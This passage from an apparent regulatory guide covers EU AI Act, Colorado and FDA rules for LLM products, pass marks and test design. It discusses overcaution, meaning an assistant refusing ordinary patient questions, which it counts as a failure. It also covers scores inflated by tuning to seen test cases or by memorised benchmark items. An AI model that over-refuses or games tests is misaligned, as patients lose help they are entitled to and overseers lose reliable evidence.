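In the courts, classification depends on whom the system assists. A system is high-risk if it is meant to help a judge research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case. This includes a tool that reads the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply. A keyword search engine is generally exempt or outside the list. The same tool is not high-risk under this heading when a law firm uses it, because lawyers act for their clients, not the court. The claims tool is also outside this heading, but a system that drafted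 the small claims court's decision would be high-risk. The list also covers arbitration and similar procedures if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

### The exception for minor tasks

A system in a listed use can escape the high-risk class if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a written decision.
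- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an application.

The exemptions cover systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission illustrates this with two chatbots for officials who decide on care or health benefits. One retrieves facts, such as the applicant's age, that the official must review, and it is exempt. The other answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies, and it is high-risk even though the official still makes the decision.

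The draft also exempts an LLM that summarises medical reports for such an official. This is harder to justify, because a summary can leave out an operation that would have qualified the applicant for help, and a busy official may not notice. The exemption is based on the assumption that the official reviews the relevant information in the reports, so the provider should make this review easy and check that officials do it.

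The exception does not apply to systems that profile people. A system profiles people if it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. The EU considers profiling risky enough to classify any such system in a listed use as high-risk, however small its task appears.

An LLM credit assessor profiles applicants because it uses their data to predict whether they will repay. The bank could not avoid the high-risk classification by calling the assessor's report "preparatory". An LLM that only sorts applications into mortgages and car loans does not profile anyone, but it would be profiling applicants if the bank also had it note how dependable each one seems.

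The exception applies only to listed uses, so it doesn't cover Class IIa medical devices. A provider that relies on it must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council rejected this and only simplified the form, according to the law firm Cooley.

### Eight features classified

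The table applies the amended Act and the draft guidelines to eight features. The third column gives the fact that would most likely decide each case.

| Feature | High-risk? | Deciding fact | High-risk requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM that assesses mortgage applicants | Yes | It evaluates creditworthiness and profiles people | 2 December 2027 |
| Bank assistant that answers questions about accounts and loans | No | It assesses nobody's creditworthiness | Not applicable |
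| LLM that helps set individual life insurance premiums | Yes | Pricing life cover is a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| LLM that checks health insurance claims | No | Claims handling is separate from pricing and risk assessment | Not applicable |
| Discharge assistant | Yes | It is a medical device in Class IIa or above | 2 August 2028 |
| LLM that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits | Exempt | The official reviews the information and the LLM evaluates nobody | Not applicable, but the provider must register it |
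| Legal research tool that applies precedents to the facts, used by a judge | Yes | It assists a court | 2 December 2027 |
| The same legal research tool, used by a law firm | No | It assists a party to the case | Not applicable |

The research tool is high-risk if its vendor sells it to both courts and law firms, because one listed purpose is enough. A vendor that wants to sell only to law firms should exclude court use consistently in its contracts, instructions and advertising.

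### What must exist before launch

The provider is responsible for most of the preparation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the July changes marked, which is useful for checking exact wording.

Risk management comes first because the other requirements depend on it. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse it could reasonably expect. It must reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. The Act also requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds it has defined in advance.

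The Act's data governance rules are hard to apply to an LLM product. The data for training, validation and testing should be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider should look for bias. But the hospital group did not train the foundation model and can't inspect most of the text it was trained on. The group can check its own leaflets, any examples it used to adapt the model, and its test cases. For the rest, it depends on the model's supplier. The Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give.

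Checking for bias can require sensitive data. To find out whether the assistant misses emergencies more often in one ethnic group, the hospital may need to know patients' ethnicity. The EU AI Act allows the use of such data only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. The hospital must also limit access to the data and delete them when it has corrected the bias or the normal retention period ends, whichever comes first.

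The provider must complete its technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Small companies can use a simplified form. The system must also record events automatically so that someone can investigate a failure. If a patient says the assistant told her to wait, the hospital needs a log of what she wrote, which version answered and whether the filter raised an alert.

Human oversight has to work in practice. The people who oversee a system need to understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, and be able to override or stop it. Suppose one employee must review 120 of the credit assessor's recommendations in an eight-hour day. She would have four minutes for each, without breaks, and would probably approve nearly all of them. The provider must design the product so that oversight is possible, and the bank must provide enough staff.

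The Act also requires appropriate accuracy, resistance to errors and attacks, and good cybersecurity, but it sets no numerical minimum. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions it gives deployers, so it has to choose figures it can defend, which is harder than meeting a number set by law.

Finally, the provider needs a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, suppliers, incidents and monitoring, and with named people responsible. The provider may scale the system to its own size. Medical device makers can add the AI requirements to their existing quality system, and banks can rely partly on the internal governance that financial law requires of them.

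### Who carries out the assessment

A conformity assessment is the formal check that the system meets all these requirements. Under EU rules, providers of high-risk systems for credit, insurance, public services, non-device triage and courts do this check themselves. No outside body has to examine an LLM credit assessor before a bank uses it. The provider signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system, and an authority may examine the file later.

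Devices get a stricter check. The notified body that assesses the discharge assistant under device law will also assess it against the AI Act, in a single procedure. This applies even if the device also falls under a listed use. Existing notified bodies can do this work for now if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of 27 July 2026 (by late January 2028). A hospital group that plans a 2028 launch should ask its notified body early whether it intends to apply.

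### What deployers owe

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant. For example, a bank that feeds ten-year-old salary records into a credit-assessment system would be at fault even if the provider had done everything right.

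Deployers must tell people when a system in a listed use makes or helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of listed system. The same duty applies to any organisation that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers who could be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. Deployers can reuse parts of the impact assessment they already do under data protection law. The duty covers only listed uses, so a hospital does not have to do this assessment for a medical device that is high-risk through the product route.

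### When a buyer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident with an LLM. Suppose a bank buys an assistant that answers questions about loans. An employee then adds a paragraph instructing it to rate each customer's ability to repay and pass the rating to the lending team. That one paragraph makes the bank the provider of a high-risk credit assessor, so the bank must complete the full set of documents and tests.

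In such cases, the Omnibus requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known failures and to give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably add such a clause, so the bank should look for it before anyone edits the instructions.

### The new dates and what applies now

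The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation does not specify which date applies to a medical device that is also in a listed use, such as emergency triage. Under the draft guidelines, the August 2028 date seems to apply, but December 2027 is the safer target.

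A system already on the market by its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that has sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling others with the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This protection may be of little use to the provider of an LLM product. If the hospital group launches the assistant in early 2028, it may avoid the requirements that take effect that August. But its supplier will probably retire the foundation model within a few years, and moving to a new one could count as a significant design change. The group would then need the whole file, so it should keep records from the start, like the bank in Singapore.

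Several other rules already apply. Since 2 August 2026, a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content, including text, in a way that software can detect. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines on these transparency duties. Organisations must help their staff develop an understanding of AI. Suppliers of foundation models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving information to companies that build on their models.

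The delay also doesn't change other laws. The discharge assistant needs its notified body's certificate under device law before launch, whether it launches in 2027 or 2029. The EU's revised consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, give borrowers the right to ask for a person to review an automated creditworthiness assessment. A bank therefore has requirements to meet for its credit assessor before December 2027.

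### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, did so only in October 2025, less than a year before the original deadline. National authorities were also late. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original deadline would have raised costs unjustifiably. For example, a small company might have paid consultants to interpret the Act in 2026 and then paid them again when the standards arrived.

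Critics can answer that companies can comply with much of the Act without a standard. A bank, for example, can already list hazards, test for bias and train its reviewers. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement. The exemption for existing systems also rewards companies that launch just before the deadline, which is a poor incentive for high-risk products.

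Some people will be worse off during the 16-month delay. For example, if a lender's LLM wrongly marks down 1% of 5,000 applicants a month, that is 800 people over the delay. If the Act had applied, a required bias test or a better-trained reviewer might have caught some of these mistakes.

Waiting is easier to justify for medical devices than for credit. Notified bodies need agreed criteria to assess devices consistently, and device law already protects patients. Banks would have assessed their own credit tools anyway, and they have long validated models. The new dates are at least fixed, so they will not slip automatically if the standards are late again. The Omnibus also tells the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and product law, which should eventually spare device makers from following two separate sets.

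### Colorado's narrower replacement

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law in any US state, which also used a "high-risk" category, but the state repealed it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a court challenge by x.AI could delay it.

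Colorado's new law drops the high-risk category and removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, in areas such as lending, insurance and health care. Most of the remaining requirements apply when an organisation makes a decision, not before it launches a product.

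A lender in Denver that uses an LLM credit assessor will have to tell applicants about the tool and keep records for three years. If it refuses someone, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. Applicants will also have the right to correct their data and have a person review the decision. The state attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by 1 January, the day the law takes effect (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). Lenders may therefore have little time to adapt their notices.

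Colorado's law is much easier to comply with than the EU's requirements, but it is a weaker check on a faulty product. An applicant can challenge a mistake in her own record but can't see whether the tool refuses people from her neighbourhood twice as often as others. Existing discrimination law still applies, so the lender has good reason to test for such disparities before launch, even though Colorado no longer requires it.

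The bank's question-answering assistant is probably outside the new law, because it is not used to make decisions. The discharge assistant's status is less certain. The law covers health care, but legislators may not have meant directing a patient to a nurse to count as a decision about access to care.

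## Setting the pass marks before testing

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against limits chosen in advance, but it lets the providers choose the numbers. Regulators in health, finance and law generally do the same. The hospital group therefore has to decide how many urgent cases its discharge assistant may miss. That number is a pass mark, which is a limit the product must meet on one kind of error.

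The group should agree its pass marks before it sees any results. If it tests first and finds that the assistant misses 3% of urgent cases, someone will argue that 3% is quite good, and by then the hospital may have announced the launch date. The group can still change a pass mark later, but it should have to explain the change to the people who agreed the old one.

### From a hazard to a number

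Medical device makers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk. The maker first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists the hazards, estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from each, adds safeguards and judges the risk that remains. After launch, it keeps collecting information and corrects its estimates. The standard sets no numerical limits because acceptable risk depends on the device's benefit, and a heart pump's benefit can justify more risk than an electric toothbrush's. A bank or law firm can use the same method.

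The group listing the hazards needs people who have seen things go wrong. A surgeon knows the complications, and a ward nurse knows what patients ask when they phone. A former patient might point out that people type "a bit breathless" because they don't want to bother anyone. The group should also consider predictable misuse, such as a woman asking about her father's operation from her own account.

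The likelihood of harm depends on how likely the assistant is to make a mistake and how likely that mistake is to hurt someone. Suppose the assistant misses ten urgent cases a month. Eight of those patients phone the ward anyway or recover, and two come to serious harm. A better filter would reduce the number of missed cases, and telling every patient which symptoms require an ambulance would reduce the harm from the cases it still missed.

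Under ISO 14971, makers should design a hazard out if they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. For drug doses, the group could let the assistant quote only the discharge letter, which is much safer than warning patients to check with a pharmacist.

Before testing, most estimates of likelihood are partly guesswork, so the group would be wise to set a pass mark for every hazard that could seriously harm someone, however unlikely it seems. The table shows four possible pass marks for the assistant.

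| Hazard | Possible harm | Main safeguard | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reassures a patient who needs urgent care | Death | A filter that alerts a nurse | Misses at most 1% of urgent cases |
| It escalates patients who do not need urgent care | A nurse reaches an urgent patient too late | Follow-up questions before it escalates | Wrongly escalates at most 10% of other cases |
| It changes the dose of a drug | Overdose | It can only quote the discharge letter | No changed doses in any test |
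| It refuses ordinary questions | The patient gives up and goes without advice | Instructions with examples of questions to answer | Refuses at most 3% of ordinary questions |

An assistant that missed ten of 400 urgent cases would fail the first pass mark, because its miss rate would be 2.5%. The group might add a fixed rule that sends anyone who mentions chest pain or calf swelling to a nurse. That would catch more clots but also send her more people with pulled muscles, so the group needs the second pass mark.

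The maker of the claims tool could do the same with deadlines. A plumber is unlikely to notice a wrong deadline and can lose his whole claim because of it, so the maker might allow that error in at most one in 1,000 drafts. It could allow clumsy sentences far more often.

### The FDA's grid

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 sets out a detailed scheme for deciding what to test and how strictly, which builders can use as a checklist. The paper is not guidance, however, and the FDA says it proposes no policy changes and does not set out the evidence that future applications will need. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington says formal policy could take months or years, based on what followed the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. The agency published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents only years later.

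The paper also covers trials with real cases and users, and voluntary files from the suppliers of foundation models, but its risk grid and its list of things to test are the most useful parts for setting pass marks. One side of the grid shows how independently a function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes its four positions:

- The function gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble.
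- It directs an action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
- It takes an action under a health professional's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other side of the grid shows the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while telling someone whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high, although both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both cases.

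The discharge assistant directs action, and a wrong answer can kill, so it belongs towards the severe end of the second position. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each reply would not make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whether to treat tools for patients as riskier, because patients may be unable to check an answer. Similarly, if an app estimates a patient's blood oxygen from a phone camera, neither the patient nor her doctor can easily tell if the figure is wrong.

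A bank could build its own grid. Explaining an overdraft fee would be near the bottom, urging a customer to move her savings would be higher, and sending the money without asking anyone would be near the top.

Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the grid resembles ISO 14971, with independence in place of the probability of harm. Independence only approximates that probability, because a person overseeing the software may catch a mistake but does not change how often the software makes one. Software that acts alone and errs once in a million cases may be safer than software that errs daily under an inattentive supervisor. The group therefore still has to measure the assistant's error rate.

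The grid also doesn't set pass marks. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each region of the grid calls for, or how the regions relate to the three legal classes of device. Lenz makes the more basic criticism that pass marks should follow from the requirements a maker sets when designing the product, and the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative AI. She thinks the FDA should arguably have addressed this before discussing risk and testing. For now, the maker has to work out the requirements using its own list of hazards.

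### Ten things to test

The FDA proposes ten elements to test in the finished product, though it doesn't expect every device to need all ten. Three cover safety, four cover clinical skill, two cover whether the product works reliably for everyone, and one covers the behavior of software that takes actions. The table gives an invented health example of each element and a counterpart from finance or law.

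| Element | Health example | Finance or legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A patient mentions a sore calf and, three messages later, breathlessness. The assistant alerts a nurse. | A customer says "the fraud team" told her to move her savings. The bank's assistant passes her to staff. |
| Staying within its scope | A patient pleads for permission to double her painkillers, and the assistant does not agree. | A customer keeps asking which fund to buy, and the assistant does not pick one. |
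| Recognising uncertainty | Advice differs on when to drive after an operation, and the assistant makes that clear. | The claims tool makes clear that it cannot tell whether a phone call created a contract. |
| Knowledge of the subject | The assistant warns a patient on a blood thinner against taking ibuprofen. | The assistant gives the right charge for repaying a mortgage early. |
| Gathering and analysing information | The assistant asks when the swelling began. | The claims tool asks when the invoice fell due. |
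| Numbers and measurements | The assistant questions a reported body temperature of 48°C. | The claims tool correctly works out the interest on an unpaid bill. |
| Communication | A patient who reads poorly can follow the advice on wound care. | A customer can follow the explanation of a loan's terms. |
| Reliability | "Chest pain" and "my chest hurts" lead to the same escalation in 20 runs. | Two wordings of a question lead to the same fee. |
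| Performance across groups | The assistant catches emergencies equally well in fluent and broken English. | The assistant explains loans equally well to customers of different backgrounds. |
| Taking actions safely | A booking agent gets a person's approval before it cancels an operation. | A payment agent gets the customer's approval before it sends money. |

A builder can do very well on the first two elements by making the product useless. An assistant that escalated every patient would miss no emergencies but would send the nurse 20,000 cases a month, and one that refused every question would never give dangerous advice. Both would fail under the FDA's scheme, which also counts over-escalation and over-refusal as failures.

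Refusals are easy to overlook because they rarely produce an incident report. If the assistant refused 10% of its 19,600 ordinary conversations, 1,960 patients a month would get no answer about a dressing or a tablet. Some would phone the ward, and the group could count those calls. Others might stop taking a medicine that worried them without telling anyone.

### What the limits mean for the nurses

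If the assistant only just met its limits, it would miss 4 of the 400 urgent cases a month and escalate the other 396. It would also wrongly escalate 1,960 of the 19,600 non-urgent cases. Nurses would receive 2,356 cases a month, only 17% of them urgent.

That is about 79 cases a day, 13 of them urgent. At ten minutes each, they would take about 13 hours a day, which one nurse on duty around the clock could manage on average. But cases don't arrive evenly through the day. If a third came between 6 and 9 p.m., they would bring more than four hours' work in three hours, and a patient with a blood clot could be waiting behind several with constipation. The group needs a second nurse in the evening, and probably another pass mark for how long an escalated patient waits.

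A nurse who finds nothing wrong in five cases out of six may start to hurry. If she wrongly dismisses 1% of the 396 real emergencies, about four more patients go without help, as many as the assistant may miss.

The group could halve the false escalations to 980, which would raise the urgent share of escalations to about 29%. But a less sensitive assistant will usually miss more urgent cases. Suppose it missed 12 instead of 4. The group would save about 163 hours of nursing a month but miss eight more patients, or one for roughly every 20 hours saved. Most hospitals would rather pay for those hours than miss the patients.

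A 10% limit is therefore defensible for a launch if there are enough nurses to take the cases. It would be harder to defend at a hospital with one nurse who also runs a ward at night. The share of those cases that are real emergencies also depends on the patients. If only 1% of conversations were urgent, then under the same two limits just 9% of the cases sent to the nurses would be real emergencies.

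The 1% limit is flawed too, because it counts all urgent cases equally. Suppose 40 of the 400 patients could die within hours and the others need to see someone the same day. An assistant that missed only four patients, all among those 40, would meet the limit despite missing 10% of the patients in the greatest danger. The group should set a stricter limit for the 40. It should also check whether the misses are concentrated in one group of patients, such as those who write in a second language.

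### Where the number comes from

The group has not yet justified its choice of 1%. It could do so by comparing the assistant with people, asking a panel or limiting the harm directly.

Comparing the assistant with people is appealing because it will take over some of their work. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as suggesting two possible comparators, a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the accepted standard of care and "a median clinician in practice". The hospital could give the same written cases to the nurses on its telephone line. If they missed 3% of the urgent ones, a 1% limit for the assistant would look demanding.

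The result of a comparison with nurses would depend on which nurses took part, and the FDA has asked whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists. Written cases also put nurses at a disadvantage, because on the phone they can hear that a patient is short of breath. Mistakes tend to vary from one nurse to another, while an LLM that misunderstands "tight calf" may do so for everyone who types it. The FDA also recognises that if a clinician and the software will work as a team, the right comparison can involve both.

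A panel is most useful for deciding which cases are urgent. Suppose five clinicians read the test cases and split three to two on a tenth of them. An assistant can't meaningfully be 99% right about cases on which the experts disagree. The group could apply the 1% limit to the cases that all five call urgent and report the rest separately. The panel could also vote on how many misses to allow, but the result would depend partly on who was on it. Surgeons who have lost a patient to a clot will probably allow fewer misses than managers who have to find enough nurses.

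Setting an absolute limit starts with estimating how many people would be harmed. If one in five missed patients comes to serious harm, four misses a month means about ten seriously harmed patients a year. The people who approve the launch should see that figure as well as the 1% miss rate. If the number of conversations grew tenfold, the same rate would mean nearly 100 seriously harmed patients a year.

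No test can prove that an LLM will never miss an emergency. A limit of zero errors makes more sense where fixed code can prevent the mistake, such as a changed dose, or where the law demands accuracy, as with the reasons a bank gives borrowers it refuses.

The group could reasonably use the nurses' performance as a minimum and then ask whether the remaining harm is tolerable. It would struggle to justify an assistant that did worse than the telephone line it partly replaced. But matching the nurses isn't enough if they are overworked and miss more than they should.

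### Disagreements over the FDA's paper

Consultation on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

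Responsibility for the pass marks is more contentious. Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for a device's safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate it (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They are right about the software, since a small clinic cannot test an LLM properly. But a maker can't control whether a hospital has a nurse free to answer an escalation. It would be fair to make the maker and the provider each responsible for the pass marks they can affect.

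Business groups have concentrated on the grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers might place similar products differently. It also fears that a slight difference in a product's position on the grid could bring much heavier requirements, tempting makers to design around the boundaries and neglect the actual risk. It agrees that the FDA should count the harm from both over-escalation and under-escalation.

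The Chamber opposes treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is sound, but it would not help the discharge assistant, whose users may act on a reply within minutes. The Chamber also dislikes the FDA's use of the term "competency" and prefers to test specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate. That approach is better for setting pass marks, because a high average across ten elements could easily hide a failure on the most important one.

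Some of these arguments predate the paper. In January 2025, Al-Faruque reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device companies, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI. The American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its routes to market.

### Can monitoring replace evidence before launch?

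If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before launch, it could in return ask makers to repeat the original tests afterwards against the same pass marks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. It is already trying a version of this exchange with the small number of devices in its TEMPO pilot.

The consultancy Innolitics strongly favours exchanging studies before launch for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of the model and one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It can also detect a change the foundation model's supplier made without notice, which no earlier study could do.

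Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will do it. The agency has said before that data collected after launch might settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority.

In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements (MedTech Dive describes more than 100 comments). Industry groups argued that existing controls were enough (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). This is another reason for caution, because patients would lose protection at both stages if makers obtained lighter testing before launch and also avoided new duties afterwards.

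Rare errors are also hard to find by monitoring. Suppose the assistant misses 5% of urgent cases, or 20 a month, and wrongly escalates 10% of non-urgent cases. About 17,660 conversations a month, including the 20 missed cases, then never reach a nurse. If clinicians review a random 500 of these conversations each month, they will find no missed cases in more than half of months. After three months, 60 patients would have gone without help, 48 more than the pass mark allows, and the group might still not know.

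The group could do better by checking which patients arrived at an emergency department soon after the assistant had reassured them. That would probably reveal the problem sooner, though it would miss patients who went to another hospital and count only people the assistant had already failed.

Monitoring is a better substitute for pre-launch testing where mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to fix. If the assistant refuses too many questions about parking, the group will see this in the first week's conversations and can rewrite an instruction. But the group needs good evidence about missed emergencies before any patient uses the assistant.

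## Testing with prepared cases: sample sizes and graders

In a test with prepared cases, the product answers written cases for which experts have already agreed on the right answers, and someone counts the errors. The hospital group can run this test before any patient depends on the discharge assistant, and again whenever the assistant changes. To show that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of urgent cases, the group needs at least 299 different urgent cases, and the assistant must escalate all of them.

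### Building the test set

The best material is what patients have already written or said. The group could use messages to its wards, transcripts from its telephone line and the records of patients who came back as emergencies. Some of those patients never contacted the hospital first, so a test set made only from calls would leave out the people slowest to ask for help. Staff would remove identifying details but should keep spelling mistakes and rambling.

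A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 urgent ones. The group would need nearly 15,000 conversations to find 299, so it has to search for urgent cases deliberately. The share of urgent cases in the test set then won't match the share in real conversations, which is one more reason not to rely on overall accuracy.

The mix of urgent cases matters too. If half of them describe crushing chest pain and only a few describe a swollen calf, an assistant could do well on the test and still miss many clots. The group could match the mix to the emergencies it saw last year, then add more cases of the deadliest kinds, which have their own stricter limit.

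The test also needs harmless cases that look urgent, such as calf pain from a pulled muscle. If the assistant wrongly escalated 80 of 1,000 non-urgent cases, the group could be 95% confident that the true rate was below its 10% limit.

### Keeping the cases secret

Developers should use one set of cases during development, and someone outside their team should hold a second set for the launch decision. Developers who see which cases failed will fix the assistant's answers to those cases, so the score on that set will rise faster than the assistant improves.

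Repeated attempts raise the chance that a version passes by luck, even if nobody sees the cases. Suppose the group tests five versions that each miss exactly 1% of urgent cases, using a fresh set each time. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The group should record every attempt, including the failures.

The foundation model must not have seen the cases either. An LLM that saw a question and its answer during training may repeat the answer without being able to handle a similar patient, a problem known as contamination. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) checked for it in a health benchmark built from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. They published some of the cases, kept the rest private, and made two models memorise the public ones. Both models scored almost perfectly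 on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the benchmark showed such a gap.

The hospital group could copy this check by writing some new cases just before the final test and comparing the scores. It should also get the supplier to agree not to keep the test cases, because every run sends them to the supplier's computers.

### How many urgent cases

Let p be the share of urgent cases that the assistant misses. If the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The group wants n to be large enough that an assistant with a true miss rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

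0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the group needs 299 cases. Here, 95% confidence means that an assistant that misses 1% or more of cases would pass the test at most one time in 20.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so n is roughly 3 ÷ p. A perfect score on n cases therefore shows that the miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A perfect score on 50 cases is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%, or about 23 missed patients a month. Showing that the claims tool meets its limit of one wrong deadline in 1,000 drafts would take nearly 3,000 drafts without an error.

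A test that allows a miss has to be larger. With one miss allowed, the chance of passing is the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one, which could fall on any of the n cases:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With p at 1%, this gives 473 cases. If the test allows up to k misses, the formula has a term for each number of misses j from 0 to k. Each term is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, times pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. With two misses allowed, the group needs 628 cases. A larger test that allows more misses costs more, but a good assistant is more likely to pass it.

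| Misses allowed | Urgent cases needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant that misses 0.5% of urgent cases, half the limit, would still usually fail all three tests. An assistant has to be much better than the limit requires to be likely to pass.

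The group must choose a row of the table before it starts. Suppose it runs 299 cases, finds one miss and then adds 174 more cases to try to pass on the second row. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1% would then have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running each case several times is useful because the assistant's replies vary. But if the assistant misunderstands a phrase in a case, it will probably fail most runs of that case, so five runs of one case give much less information than one run for each of five different patients.

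The within-case correlation measures how alike the runs of a case are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every run of a case gives the same result. With m runs per case and a correlation of ρ, the test is worth this many independent cases:

number of cases × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 300 cases, five runs each and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same case, the effective sample size is 1,500 ÷ 3.4, or about 441. Each further run adds less, and even with unlimited runs the effective sample size could not exceed 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500.

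A test with no misses gives no evidence about whether misses cluster, so the group can't use it to estimate the correlation. The cautious choice is to treat 300 cases as a sample of 300, even if each is run several times, and to use the extra runs to find the cases on which the assistant is unreliable.

### What the ChatGPT Health test measured

Small changes to a case create the same problem as repeated runs, as a test of ChatGPT Health shows. In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched this consumer health chatbot, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave it 60 cases written by clinicians. The cases came from 30 scenarios, each with and without data such as blood results. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, changing the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether the message included a potentially misleading remark. In each of its 960 replies, the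 chatbot had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure represents 33 of 64 replies, which covered only two illnesses. The chatbot under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations in the cases don't affect its answers.

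During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged in 17% of replies. Neither 17% nor 52% is a good estimate for real patients, because the figure depends on which illnesses are tested. The asthma result is still valuable, since a launch test should find any kind of emergency that a product almost always gets wrong.

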